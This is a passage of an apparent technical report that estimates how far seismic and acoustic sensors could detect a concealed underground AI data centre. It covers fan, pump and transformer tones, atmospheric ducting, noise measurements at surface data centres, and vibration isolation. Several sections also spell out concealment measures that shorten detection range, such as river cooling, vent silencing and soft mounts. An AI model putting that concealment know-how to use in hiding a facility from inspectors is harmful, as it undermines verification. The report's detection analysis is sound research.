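A transformer hums at twice the grid frequency, so if the grid varies by 0.02 Hz, the hum varies by 0.04 Hz and stays within one frequency bin for recordings of up to about 25 seconds. But the analyst can record the mains frequency and correct for these changes, then average the hum coherently over a whole day. The Norwegian team made this correction for a hydroelectric generator. Duckworth's slides show that DARPA's system did much the same, using the 60 Hz magnetic field from mains electricity as a reference.

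The table gives the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio compared with a one-second record.

| Tone | Time in one bin | 15 minutes | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz, tower fan | 500 s | 26 times | 81 times |
| 20 Hz, ventilation fan | 50 s | 15 times | 46 times |
| 120 Hz, transformer, no reference | 25 s | 12 times | 38 times |
| 120 Hz, transformer, mains reference | All day | 30 times | 290 times |

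### Signal-to-noise ratios and ranges

The next table uses a force of 400 N at all three frequencies to make the effect of frequency easy to see. The balance standard supports this value only for the 20 Hz fan. Eight cooling-tower fans together would exert about 370 N at 2 Hz, but they would exert it at the surface, and a long record would separate their tones unless they turned at the same speed. The force of a transformer on its foundation at 120 Hz is a guess. If it is 40 N, the 120 Hz ratios are all ten times too high.

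Each cell gives the signal-to-noise ratios at a quiet site after one second, 15 minutes and one day. At a noisy site, every ratio is 100 times lower. The figures for 120 Hz assume a mains reference.

| Tone and rock | 1 km | 3 km | 10 km | 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz, high Q | 0.02 / 0.4 / 1.3 | <0.01 / 0.1 / 0.4 | <0.01 / 0.04 / 0.1 | <0.01 / 0.01 / 0.04 |
| 2 Hz, low Q | 0.02 / 0.4 / 1.3 | <0.01 / 0.1 / 0.4 | <0.01 / 0.03 / 0.09 | <0.01 / <0.01 / 0.01 |
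| 20 Hz, high Q | 1.6 / 23 / 72 | 0.5 / 7.2 / 22 | 0.1 / 1.7 / 5.2 | 0.02 / 0.3 / 0.8 |
| 20 Hz, low Q | 1.1 / 16 / 49 | 0.2 / 2.3 / 7.1 | <0.01 / 0.04 / 0.1 | all <0.01 |
| 120 Hz, high Q | 7.9 / 240 / 2,300 | 1.7 / 51 / 500 | 0.1 / 3.2 / 32 | <0.01 / 0.01 / 0.1 |
| 120 Hz, low Q | 0.8 / 24 / 240 | <0.01 / 0.05 / 0.5 | all <0.01 | all <0.01 |

With a threshold of 5, these ratios give the following ranges, measured from the machine itself.

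| Tone and rock | Quiet site, 15 minutes | Quiet site, one day | Noisy site, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz, high or low Q | 0.1 km | 0.3 km | under 0.01 km |
| 20 Hz, high Q | 4.1 km | 10 km | 0.15 km |
| 20 Hz, low Q | 2.0 km | 3.5 km | 0.14 km |
| 120 Hz, high Q | 8.7 km | 16 km | 3.0 km |
| 120 Hz, low Q | 1.5 km | 2.2 km | 0.8 km |

A single sensor on quiet ground could therefore detect one ventilation fan from between 3.5 and 10 km away after a day. At a noisy site, the range is less than the plant's depth of 200 m, so a sensor on the surface directly above would miss the fan. Even at the quiet site, the internal noise of JASON's geophone would cut the one-day range to between 400 and 470 m, which is consistent with the study's limit of about 1 km.

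The 2 Hz tone would travel farthest, but it starts too weak for this to matter much. For a given force, ground velocity is proportional to frequency, so it is ten times lower at 2 Hz than at 20 Hz, while the background noise is ten times higher. Waves from a tower at the surface would weaken less with distance than the formula assumes. With the Siberian spreading exponent of 0.6 beyond the first 1.5 km, the amplitude at 10 km would be about twice what the formula gives, which is still far too low to detect.

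The long ranges at 120 Hz are the least useful, because a mains reference strengthens the hum of every other transformer on the grid, and any electrical pickup in the recording equipment, as much as it strengthens the data centre's hum. Almost any inhabited place has many above-ground transformers within 16 km.

### More machines, sensors and recording time

The four ventilation fans together would double the signal if their tones fell into the same frequency bin. With a day of recording at a quiet site, this would extend the detection range from 3.5 to 4.5 km in low-Q rock and from 10 to 16 km in high-Q rock. If the fans' speeds differed by more than 0.02 Hz, they would produce separate tones, each detectable only as far away as the tone of a single fan. The plant's many pumps would add nothing to the signal at 20 Hz.

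Combining tones at different frequencies can still make a detection more certain. Ladd and colleagues built a second detector that looked for tones at 75.2, 100 and 150 Hz together, giving the strongest tone more weight. It found all nine starts and ten stops in the recording from 200 m, with one false alarm. But the analyst has to know the frequencies in advance, which is unlikely for a hidden plant.

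An array of 100 sensors would ideally improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. That would extend the fan's one-day range to 7–38 km at a quiet site and 1.0–1.4 km at a noisy one. The drift in the fan's speed would not spoil this gain. Bokelmann and Baisch found that the phase of the German tone changed during the day in nearly the same way at five stations, so the phase differences between stations stayed nearly constant.

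Uneven rock is a bigger problem for an array. Claassen warns in *The Feasibility of Monitoring Continuous Wave Sources with Seismic Arrays* that it limits how far apart sensors can be and still record matching waves, which limits the array's size and gain. The tone can also reach the array along several paths, and noise from other machines may be correlated with the tone. A factor of ten from 100 sensors is therefore an upper limit, and the 38 km range is very optimistic.

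Permanent sensors can record for much longer. For a fan that keeps a fixed speed, a month of data improves on a day's by a factor of 2.3, giving a range of 4.8 to 18 km at a quiet site. *Performance and outlook for the SADAR array network* (Nyffenegger, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a year of continuous monitoring with several compact, permanent buried arrays at a carbon dioxide storage site. The arrays were used to detect small earthquakes, but the same arrangement would suit a search for steady tones.

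Burying the sensors would also reduce wind noise. At a hard-rock mine in New York State, winds of up to 8 m/s had no effect on noise above 3 Hz at a depth of 335 m, although winds above 2 m/s raised it at the surface, according to *High frequency (1-100 Hz) noise and signal recorded at different depths*.

A wide search would be expensive even at the better ranges. Covering 10,000 km² of quiet ground would take at least 30 sensors with a range of 10 km, 260 with a range of 3.5 km, or more than 3,000 with a range of 1 km. Access would also be a problem, because all the sensors would have to be in the country under suspicion.

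### The assumptions that matter most

The detection range depends most on the force that reaches the rock and on the background noise. Reducing the force from 400 to 40 N, or raising the noise tenfold, cuts the fan's one-day range from 3.5–10 km to 1.0–1.4 km. The two values of vQ differ by a factor of 11 but change the range only about threefold. Absorption has even less effect at short distances, where spreading causes most of the loss.

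An observer can measure the noise before choosing a sensor site, and can estimate vQ from quarry blasts or a vibrator. The force is much harder to estimate. Balance and dirt alone could change it by a factor of two or more, and the mounts and foundation could reduce it by a much larger factor.

Treating the rock as uniform is another simplification. A wave arriving at the surface can produce up to twice the motion in the table, and soft soil can amplify some tones further. Fractures and tunnels could weaken the tone by as much or more. Ranges calculated this way could easily be wrong by a factor of three, even if the force used is correct.

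### Comparison with recorded machines

The ventilation fans at the Homestake mine provide the closest comparison. In 128-second records, seismometers 1,250 m down picked up the fans' tone at less than three times the background amplitude. *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015) says underground noise above a few hertz approaches the global low-noise model. At that noise level, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.6 for a 400 N force at 5 Hz. The agreement may be partly luck, because nobody reported the force of the Homestake fans and a large mine fan could exert more than 400 N.

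A computer simulation at Sandia supports the formula in a simpler setting. *Detection of Buried Machinery in Underground Tunnels Using Three-Dimensional Seismic Gradiometry* (Hoots, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) models a valve slamming shut in a tunnel 100 m deep in hard rock. The valve's force of 8,000 N moved the ground at speeds of the order of nanometres per second. The formula gives about 3 nm/s at 1 km for P waves at the valve's frequency of 50 Hz. Hoots and colleagues could locate the valve from the simulated waves using three small arrays of ten sensors each. The valve's force is 20 times the fan's, but each closure produces a single brief pulse, so an observer cannot average the signal over a day unless the valve keeps closing at regular intervals.

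The machine in the Sandia field test produced a stronger signal than the formula predicts. For a force of 400 N at 75 Hz, the formula gives a tone a little under 30 dB above quiet-site noise at 200 m, but Ladd and colleagues measured nearly 50 dB. The machine may have exerted more force, or stood on soft ground, which moves much more than hard rock under the same force. A test at the surface can therefore make a buried machine seem easier to detect than it would be.

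Scientists who send steady tones through rock use far more force than a fan exerts. In *Monitoring Temporal Variation of Seismic Velocity Using an Accurately Controlled Vibration Source*, Yamoaka, Ikuta and colleagues used rotating weights on exposed granite near Kobe, Japan, to produce a force of 20 tons, about 490 times that of the fan. They recorded the waves with borehole seismometers at depths of 800 and 1,800 m. At the same frequency, a perfectly steady fan would have to be recorded for about 240,000 times as long to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, or nearly three days for each second of the Japanese signal.

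The German tone does not fit the formula well. If its source was a 300-tonne rotor that exerted 25,000 N through imbalance, the formula gives 1.1 nm/s at 1 km, and the Siberian values for spreading and absorption reduce this to 0.02 nm/s at 200 km. Bokelmann and Baisch recorded 3 to 8 nm/s, at least 100 times as much. Several generators turning in step, surging water in a turbine or soft ground under the plant could explain part of the difference. Whatever the reason, the source was probably far stronger than 25,000 N of imbalance in hard rock. If so, a year of recording would be much too short to detect a single tower fan at the same distance.

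Measurements at two other underground laboratories suggest that 400 N may be too high for machines in a well-built facility. At 35 m from the fan, the formula gives 4.7 nm/s, nearly 50 times the quiet-site noise in a 1 Hz band, although the formula is only approximate so close to the source. But Badaracco and colleagues found no clear sign of KAGRA's compressor at that distance. *The environmental low-frequency background for macro-calorimeters at the millikelvin scale* (2024) reports that local disturbances near one seismometer in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory did not appear at another about 130 m away. That comparison used the total vibration, which could hide a weak tone.

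A 20 Hz tone would be lost in quiet-site noise at 35 m, even in a one-second record, only if the force on the rock were below about 10 N. If the reference plant's fan exerted only that much force, a sensor on quiet ground would need to be within 400 m to detect the tone in a day of recording.

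## Sound and infrasound from vents and cooling equipment

If only about 10 N of a ventilation fan's force reaches the rock, the fan may be easier to detect by its sound. Even a fan that exerts the full 400 N sends only about a microwatt of seismic waves into the ground, and it sends far more energy into the air. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) gives a formula for cooling towers with propeller fans. A 1-horsepower fan has a sound power of 95 dB relative to a trillionth of a watt, and every tenfold increase in fan power adds 10 dB, so about four millionths of the shaft power becomes sound. If the same fraction held for a ventilation fan that draws 55 kW, it would radiate about 0.2 W of sound, some 200,000 times as much power as it puts into the rock.

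### How sound gets out of the rock

The rock above the halls blocks nearly all of this sound. Hard rock is so much denser and stiffer than air that only about 0.01% of a sound wave's energy passes from one into the other. Sound that travels up through the rock must cross that boundary twice, which leaves about one part in 70 million of its energy.

Sound escapes much more easily through the ventilation tunnels. Moving 165 m³ of air per second at 10 m/s takes a tunnel about 4.6 m across. Sound travels more than 30 times faster than this airflow, so it escapes through the intake as well as the exhaust. A tunnel also keeps sound from spreading out. 500 m of smooth-walled tunnel would absorb only about 3% of the amplitude at 20 Hz and 9% at 198 Hz, though rough rock would absorb more.

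Low tones have trouble at the tunnel mouth. When a long wave arrives there, the air outside moves aside so easily that little pressure builds up, and most of the wave reflects back down the tunnel. For a round opening of radius a in a flat hillside, the fraction of the energy that escapes is about

2 (2πfa/c)²

where f is the frequency and c is the speed of sound. This holds while the wavelength is much longer than the opening's circumference. A 4.6 m tunnel lets out about 1.4% of the energy at 2 Hz. At 20 Hz the approximation fails, and a fuller calculation gives about 60%. A vent 1 m across would let out only 7% at 20 Hz. The reflected sound can still escape later. A 500 m tunnel open at both ends resonates about every 0.34 Hz, so a tone close to a resonance builds up inside and more of it gets out.

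Changes in a tunnel's width also filter tones. If the tunnel widens to four times its cross-sectional area for 4.25 m, a quarter of a wavelength at 20 Hz, the wide part reflects nearly 80% of the sound energy at 20 Hz but almost none at 40 Hz. Sound-absorbing lining works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, which is roughly 0.4 m for the ventilation fans' 198 Hz blade tone and over 4 m for their 19.8 Hz shaft-rate tone. An operator could therefore silence the blade tone fairly cheaply, but not the shaft-rate tone.

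Fans produce sound at their shaft rate because their blades differ slightly. If the blades were identical, the pressure pattern would repeat each time a blade passed, and there would be no sound at the shaft rate. *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (2026) warns that fans turning at 20 to 30 Hz can shake a detector's optical benches through the air, so this sound is not negligible at these frequencies.

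### Sending the heat elsewhere

Dry coolers and cooling towers are much louder than a vent, but a hidden plant might not need them nearby because it could release its heat into a river instead. Releasing 100 MW into a river that carries 100 m³ of water per second would warm the river by about 0.24 °C once the water had mixed. This design needs no outdoor fans, although its pumps would put some sound into the water.

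Groundwater is harder to use at this scale. The plant would need about 200,000 m³ a day, which would take nearly 50 wells supplying 50 litres per second each, and probably as many again to return the water. Each supply well would also have a pump.

A third option is a cooling tower several kilometres away. A pair of pipes 1.2 m across and 5 km long would add very roughly 0.6 MW to the pumping power, which is small for a 100 MW plant. The sound would then lead a listener to the tower, which could stand beside a factory or power station with towers of its own.

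With any of these designs, water-cooled coils could also remove the 3 MW of heat that leaks into the halls' air. The plant would then need outside air only for its staff, about 0.5 m³/s for 50 people, and the vents could be very small. But whenever backup diesel generators ran, they would need a lot of air and their exhausts would be loud.

### How the atmosphere carries sound

Air absorbs little energy at low frequencies. Typical losses are about 1 dB per kilometre at 250 Hz, 0.1 dB at 63 Hz and less than 0.01 dB at 10 Hz. *Tactical Infrasound* (Stubbs, Brenner and colleagues, 2005), a JASON study for the US Army, explains that the loss from friction between air molecules grows with the square of the frequency. Over 10 km, wind and temperature matter far more than absorption because they bend the sound's path.

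Sound bends towards air where its effective speed, the speed of sound plus the wind's speed in the direction of travel, is lower. On a sunny day the air cools with height, so sound from a fan bends upwards and leaves a shadow zone near the ground. On a clear night the ground cools the lowest air, and sound bends back down. It can then travel a long way in a duct between the ground and the warmer air above. Wind that strengthens with height also bends sound down if it is travelling downwind, and up if it is travelling upwind. If the effective speed rises from 340 m/s at the ground to 350 m/s higher up, the duct traps all sound that leaves within about 14 degrees of horizontal.

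Sound also weakens more slowly with distance in an atmospheric duct. *Low frequency noise from large wind turbines* describes measurements at 8 to 16 Hz in which the level downwind, beyond a certain range, fell by only 3 dB per doubling of distance instead of the usual 6 dB in open air.

Favourable winds about 50 km up can also bend sound back to the ground, and Stubbs and colleagues estimate that this path carries frequencies of up to about 100 Hz. The hot air above about 110 km always bends sound back, but the sound reaches the ground no closer than about 200 km from the source. Most of the energy above 2 Hz is lost on the way, so this path would not carry the blade tones of cooling fans.

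Some sound still reaches shadow zones. Infrasound sensors in the Netherlands detected explosions at distances of 3 to 70 km where a calculation of the sound's path predicted that no sound would arrive. Turbulence and diffraction (the bending of long waves around obstacles) probably carried the sound there, but Stubbs and colleagues could not tell which contributed more.

The study lists underground facilities among the targets of the Army's infrasound stations, which were meant to work at ranges of up to 100 km, but it gives no results for these facilities. Its best example of a steady tone from a fixed structure is the 8.5 Hz tone of the Tappan Zee Bridge near New York, which researchers detected from more than 8 km away in the 1970s.

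It also estimates that a tank's 25 Hz tone, at a level of 90 dB, would be detectable about 35 km away against a background of 16 dB. (Sound levels in air are relative to a pressure of 20 micropascals.) The study does not give the distance from the tank at which the level is 90 dB. If that distance is 1 m, ordinary spreading would reduce the tone to 16 dB at 5 km, so the estimate looks optimistic.

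### Wind noise and filters

Wind noise comes from eddies of many sizes that gusts carry past the sensor. In well-developed turbulence, an eddy's speed grows with the cube root of its size. Stubbs and colleagues derived from this that the noise power per hertz is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency, which agrees with measurements. The noise therefore drops by 30 dB between 2 and 20 Hz, so they advised the Army to listen up to 100 Hz instead of stopping at the traditional infrasound limit of 20 Hz.

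The usual wind-noise filter is a set of porous hoses that lets air pressure reach the sensor from many points at once. The noise differs from point to point and partly cancels, while a long sound wave has nearly the same pressure all along the hoses. This stops working when the filter is about as wide as the wavelength. A circular filter cancels sound travelling horizontally if its diameter is 1.2 times the wavelength, so one 32 m across would block the 13 Hz blade tone of the reference plant's tower fans. The Army's filters were about 12 m wide and began to lose sensitivity above 25 Hz.

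Arrays also reduce wind noise. *Atmospheric Newtonian Noise May Constrain Third-Generation Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2025) points out that wind dominates the published noise spectra of the stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests. The background of real sound waves is therefore weaker than those spectra suggest. These stations would be of little use for finding fans, because they record only up to about 10 Hz and are thousands of kilometres apart.

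### A wind farm recorded 90 km away

The best evidence that rotating blades can be detected at long range comes from New Mexico. In February 2014, Marcillo, Arrowsmith and colleagues placed arrays of infrasound sensors 13, 54, 90 and 126 km from a wind farm with 60 turbines of 1.6 MW each. *On infrasound generated by wind farms and its propagation* reports that the three nearer arrays recorded a tone at 0.879 Hz and its harmonics. A three-bladed rotor produces this tone at 17.6 turns a minute, which is within the range expected for these turbines. The team could not check the actual speed because the operator's records were not public.

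The tone was detected 9.4% of the time at 13 km, 3.1% at 54 km and 0.9% at 90 km, or about six hours of the month at the last array. Depending on the array, 61 to 85% of the detections came at night. Weather balloons showed ducts between 200 and 1,800 m high, mostly at night, and the 90 km array detected the tone more often when the ducts were strong. But on two days with strong ducts, none of the arrays detected the farm. The balloons went up only twice a day from one place, so they may have missed changes along the path.

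During detections, the average level at 0.879 Hz was 57 dB per hertz at 13 km, by day and at night. At 54 km it was 61 dB by day and 53 dB at night, and at 90 km it was 54 and 48 dB. These figures include background noise and exclude times when the tone was too weak to detect, so they do not show how quickly the sound faded with distance. The 54 km array was also a few hundred metres from a motorway.

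The team counted a detection whenever the spectrum at 0.879 Hz was more than two standard deviations above its trend. Random noise could pass this test a few per cent of the time, so the 0.9% at 90 km would not be convincing by itself. The direction of the sound is better evidence, because the most common bearing at all three arrays was within 2 degrees of the true one. At the array 126 km away, the bearings did not cluster around the farm's direction, and the team suspect that a mountain range in between disrupted the duct.

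Cooling fans turn much faster than wind turbines:

| Rotor | Diameter | Blade-passing frequency | Wavelength in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine in New Mexico | 82.5 m | 0.88 Hz | 390 m |
| Cooling-tower fan | 8 m | 13 Hz | 26 m |
| Dry-cooler fan | 1 m | 90 Hz | 3.8 m |
| Ventilation fan | 2 m (assumed) | 165 or 198 Hz | 2.1 or 1.7 m |

The higher frequency helps a listener. By the cube rule, wind noise at 13 Hz is about 35 dB lower than at 0.88 Hz. A wavelength of 26 m also fits easily into a duct a few hundred metres high, whereas the turbines' 390 m wave barely fits. (Marcillo and colleagues calculated that their tone's first harmonics would arrive 3 to 5 dB stronger than the fundamental for this reason.)

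But if each of the reference plant's eight tower fans draws 110 kW, together they use only about a hundredth of the wind farm's capacity. They would be 20 dB quieter if the same share of power became tonal sound. The share is probably smaller, because a turbine's pulses come from its blades sweeping through wind of uneven speed, and the air flows more steadily through a fan inside a cooling tower.

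### Measurements near surface data centres

Data centres above ground use the same kinds of fans, and their neighbours have complained about the noise, but careful measurements are scarce. Bray and Dominici searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no peer-reviewed sound measurements of any named large data centre in the United States. The levels they collected from other sources range from 39 to over 70 dBA. Many came from residents' own meters, and some were measured beside equipment while others were measured at houses. The A-weighting used in dBA imitates human hearing. It subtracts about 19 dB at 100 Hz and 50 dB at 20 Hz, so dBA levels are a poor measure of infrasound.

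The frequencies are more consistent than the levels. Most reported tones were between 70 and 140 Hz, which includes the 90 Hz assumed for the reference plant's dry coolers. Consultants found a 118 Hz tone in the soundtrack of a news broadcast from a site near Williston, North Dakota. The tone fits a six-bladed fan turning at about 1,180 revolutions per minute. The recording was uncalibrated, so it gives the frequency but not the level.

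Some of the most detailed public measurements come from Prince William County, Virginia, where the acoustician David Nelson visited several data centres. *Site Visit Data and Observations* (Nelson, 2025) reports a slowly pulsing tone near 30 Hz, just too quiet to hear. Nelson attributed the pulsing to beating between two identical machines, and thought the most likely source was a site with cooling towers a mile away. People can hear 30 Hz only above about 60 dB. If the tone was at 55 dB, a source a mile away would have had to radiate about 5 W, which is more than the formula gives for all eight tower fans of the reference plant across all frequencies. The source may have been closer, or the weather may have strengthened the sound.

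That April, Nelson recorded for several days in a neighbourhood beside an Amazon data centre. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports a continuous 55 Hz tone of about 51 dB at every location. Apart from that tone, he could not reliably separate the data centre's noise from traffic, but he estimated that the data centre added 2 to 4 dB at low frequencies. After his first visit he had listed a 90 Hz tone as data-centre noise, but the longer recording showed that it was strongest from about 3 to 7 a.m., and he was told it came from a railway yard.

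Epsilon Associates' *Reference Sound Level Report* (2026), written for a developer, is unusual in covering infrasound. The company measured for a day with three microphones placed roughly 75 to 200 m from the equipment at a data centre in Georgia. The cooling equipment was essentially inaudible, but the site was drawing only 120 kW, under 5% of its design load. When two 3 MW diesel generators ran, the level in the band around 6.3 Hz was 11 to 19 dB higher than later that evening. At 6 a.m., with the generators off, the level in the band around 12.5 Hz was 12 to 16 dB above the neighbouring bands at all three microphones. It was almost the same at each microphone, so the source was probably not close by. The report does not identify the source, but the frequency is close to that of a large cooling-tower fan.

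### Complaints and lawsuits

At least six lawsuits over data-centre noise began in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026). One concerns Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Microsoft traced a hum there to cooling fans running at high speed and admitted that the tone had travelled farther than it expected (*Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter*, 2026). The company said in June that limiting the fans had fully resolved the problem, but residents sued in late July. The update gives no spectrum or distance for the hum.

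The lawsuit claims that much of the hum is infrasound, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. No published measurement supports this, and the tones recorded at other data centres were mostly well above 20 Hz. The suit also mentions levels of 48 to 60 dB, according to PC Gamer's *Wisconsin residents file class action lawsuit against Microsoft*. *Valenzuela et al v Alliance Cloud Services LLC* (2026), a complaint about a site in Michigan, gives the same range as a general figure for data centres, so it is not a measurement of either site.

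In Vineland, New Jersey, a county inspection in March led to a violation notice for noise above 50 dB at night, according to a lawsuit described by Government Technology. In *Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center* (Corin, 2026), a man who lives about half a mile from the data center said the hum was often worse at night. His account is consistent with how sound travels but does not prove where the hum came from.

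The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026) reports that some neighbours of data centres say constant low-frequency vibration is ruining their health. *Noise & Infrasound*, a guide for residents from the city of Linn Valley, describes research linking measured data-centre noise to particular illnesses as limited. The symptoms may be real, but they can't be used to determine a sound's frequency or how far away a sensor could detect it.

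### When sound travels farther than ground vibration

Epsilon's midnight readings give a rough background level for estimating range, about 40 dB in a 1 Hz band between 12 and 20 Hz. The range estimates assume that the reference plant has a conventional cooling tower and that 1% of its fans' sound power is in the 13 Hz blade tone. If the fans' speeds stay within 0.1% of one another, a 15-minute record could reveal the tone at about 30 dB, with the same threshold as for ground vibration. The table shows how the range depends on the weather.

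| Conditions | Range of the 13 Hz tone |
|---|---|
| Calm night, ordinary spreading | 2.5 km |
| Calm night, with a duct that slows the weakening beyond 1 km | 6 km |
| Wind raises the noise by 20 dB | 0.25 km |

The 1% is a guess. A share of 10% would triple the first range, and 0.1% would cut it to 0.8 km. The longest range in the reactor tests was 914 m, so an estimate of several kilometres for a cooling tower goes beyond what anyone has shown.

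In the same 15 minutes, a seismometer on quiet ground could detect a ventilation fan from 2.0 to 4.1 km away if the full 400 N reached the rock. Sound and ground vibration would then have similar detection ranges. If only 10 N reached the rock, a seismometer on the surface directly above the fan would not detect it, and the cooling tower's sound would be detectable from much farther away. Sound therefore has the longer detection range when the plant has fans in the open and its underground machines are well isolated from the rock, provided the listener is downwind on a calm night.

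Cool nights can also make a facility harder to detect by sound, because fans often slow down when the air is cold. But residents quoted in *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024) said that data centres cooled with outside air were loudest at about 50°F (10°C), when their fans were drawing in the most air.

Ground vibration is more useful than sound for detection if the plant sends its heat into a river and silences its vents. If a tenth of a ventilation fan's sound is in its 165 Hz blade tone and half of that leaves through the exhaust, a microphone might detect the tone from about 1.4 km away on a calm night. A silencer that removed 25 dB would cut this distance to less than 100 m but would not reduce the force on the rock.

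## Vibration isolation and what it leaves

Mounts under a machine can greatly reduce the force that reaches the rock, which silencing a vent does not do. The seismic range estimates assumed that all the force from an unbalanced rotor reached the rock, which would be unusual even in an office block. Engineers routinely put springs or rubber under fans, pumps and chillers so that people in the building do not hear or feel them. GSA's *Vibration Isolation, and Seismic Design for Mechanical Systems*, an older standard for US federal buildings, tells designers to isolate all moving equipment. The University of Houston's *Vibration Isolation* (2023), a building specification, requires the contractor to choose isolators that help keep rooms within recommended noise limits. A military specification on WBDG, an online library of US building standards, covers mounts and flexible connectors for pipes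 and ducts. Isolated machinery is therefore not a sign that an operator is hiding something, and a realistic range estimate has to allow for isolation.

### How a mount reduces the force

A machine on soft mounts behaves like a weight on a spring, and its natural frequency f₀ is the rate at which it would bounce if someone pushed it down and let go. When a force pushes on the machine at a much higher frequency f, the machine hardly moves before the force reverses. The mounts pass on only their stiffness multiplied by that small movement. Without damping, the transmissibility, or fraction of the force that gets through, is

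T = 1 / |1 − (f/f₀)²|

If the mounts have a natural frequency of 5 Hz, a 25 Hz force has a frequency ratio of 5, so T is 1/24. Near 5 Hz the mounts amplify the force, and only damping limits the amplification. They reduce the force only when f is greater than √2 f₀, or about 7 Hz.

The natural frequency is about 0.5/√d hertz, where d is the distance in metres that the mount compresses under the machine's weight. In the Department of Defense guide's examples, a thin ribbed rubber pad compresses by 1.6 mm, which gives a natural frequency of about 12 Hz, and a steel spring compresses by 25 mm, which gives about 3 Hz. A 5 Hz mount compresses by 10 mm. Designers generally choose 5 Hz or more because softer mounts make the machine less stable sideways, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Vibration Isolation* (1979), a US government handbook.

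The table applies the formula to the reference plant's tones on a 50 Hz grid.

| Tone | 12 Hz rubber pads | 5 Hz mounts | 3 Hz springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower fan, 2.2 Hz | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Ventilation fan, 16.5 Hz | 1.1 | 1/10 | 1/29 |
| Main pump, 24.7 Hz | 1/3 | 1/23 | 1/67 |
| Chiller, 49.6 Hz | 1/16 | 1/97 | 1/270 |
| Transformer, 100 Hz | 1/68 | 1/400 | 1/1,100 |

None of these mounts helps with the shaft rate of a large tower fan, and rubber pads would slightly amplify the ventilation fan's tone.

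Well above the mounts' natural frequency, the force they transmit from a given rotor hardly depends on its speed. The unbalanced force grows with the square of the speed, but T, the fraction transmitted, shrinks with the square of the speed, so the two effects nearly cancel. At 20 Hz a ventilation fan exerts 400 N, of which 5 Hz mounts transmit 27 N. At 10 Hz it exerts 100 N, and the mounts transmit a third of that, or 33 N. Slowing an isolated fan therefore does not reduce its force on the rock, although the same force moves distant ground less at a lower frequency.

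A machine also passes through the natural frequency of its mounts whenever it starts or stops. This usually takes only a moment, but the Department of Defense guide treats large machines that gain or lose speed slowly as a special problem, because they can shake violently as they pass through that frequency. A seismometer might record a short burst of vibration at that point, even if it could not detect the machine running normally.

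Engineers can also fix a machine to an inertia base, a heavy block, usually of concrete, that rests on the mounts. *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, a military manual that the Department of Defense guide replaced, describes such blocks and stiff steel frames that keep a machine and its motor aligned. If the block doubles the total weight and the springs stay the same, the natural frequency falls from 5 to 3.5 Hz, and T at 25 Hz falls from 1/24 to 1/49. If stiffer springs carry the extra weight, the natural frequency and T don't change, but the machine moves less.

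A two-stage mount has a second mass between two layers of springs. Well above its resonances, T falls with the fourth power of frequency instead of the square. The drawback is a second resonance, which can land on the tone that matters. If the two layers together are as soft as a 5 Hz mount and the middle mass is a fifth as heavy as the machine, the handbook's equations put the second resonance at about 23 Hz. The mount then passes a fifth of a 25 Hz force, more than a simple mount would. If the middle mass is instead as heavy as the machine, T at 25 Hz is about 1/107.

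### Why installed mounts do worse than the formula

The military manual grades mounts by the ratio of the machine's frequency to the mount's natural frequency. It rates a ratio of 5 as "low" isolation, although the formula gives a 96% reduction. Isolation is "fair" from a ratio of 6 and "high" above 10. The manual calls percentages like 95 or 98 "clearly erroneous" when they are calculated without the mass and stiffness of the floor.

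The formula assumes that the floor does not move. According to the Department of Defense guide, a typical concrete floor sags 6 to 13 mm under its load. A 5 Hz mount compresses about as much, so the floor acts as a spring of similar softness. If a concrete floor's natural frequency matches the machine's speed, the floor's vibration can build up about twentyfold by resonance, enough to undo most of a 24-fold reduction by the mount. Even a slab poured on the ground moves a little, because the earth under it yields.

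The guide makes an exception for machines on extensive bedrock, where the formula applies directly. Unless the machines stand on a raised floor, mounts in a hall cut into hard rock should therefore perform closer to the formula than the same mounts in an office block, and the machines should be harder to detect.

In any building, rigid connections to a machine can carry vibration past its soft mounts. The National Bureau of Standards handbook describes a softly mounted diesel engine whose exhaust pipe is still rigidly attached to the surrounding enclosure. Water pipes, ducts and stiff cables can cause the same problem. If 5 Hz mounts pass 4% of a pump's force and a pipe carries another 10% in step with it, the total is 14%, a reduction by a factor of only about 7. Perfect mounts would raise that factor to 10 at most.

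At higher frequencies the mounts resonate, because waves travel back and forth inside the rubber or the coils of a spring. According to the handbook, the first of these resonances occurs at more than 20 times the natural frequency, or above about 110 Hz for a 5 Hz mount. In its calculations for one heavily filled rubber, these resonances raise transmission by about 20 dB at high frequencies. A machine's metal feet can also resonate, with much less damping than rubber. A pump's 25 Hz tone is too low for internal resonances to matter, but a transformer's 120 Hz hum and a pump's 148 Hz vane tone may pass through the mounts more strongly than the formula predicts.

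### Tracing the machines at Virgo

Gravitational-wave observatories have some of the best measurements of how well isolation works in practice, because their staff can switch off the air conditioning and measure the difference. Virgo's mirrors at the ends of its 3 km arms stand in two nearly identical buildings, each with separate foundations for the mirror's platform, the walls and the machinery. *Reducing the Virgo site infrastructure noise* (Fiori, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the air conditioning was still the main source of vibration in the hall floor between 10 and 100 Hz. *Modeling Newtonian noise of acoustic origin in the Virgo gravitational wave detector* (2026) reports that it also raised the sound pressure in the halls by up to 100 times in parts of the range from 1 to 150 Hz.

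The staff switch machines off in turn to find the source of each line. One list in the Virgo logbook sorts nearly 50 lines and broader bumps from the two end buildings. Seventeen came from the air handlers, the cabinets whose fans push air through the ducts. These included lines at 13.4 and 24.9 Hz, which match the speeds of the fan and its motor. The boilers, water pumps and chillers produced a small group, mostly between 46 and 49 Hz. Nineteen were always present, so the staff could not assign them to particular machines, though they suspected that most came from the vacuum equipment.

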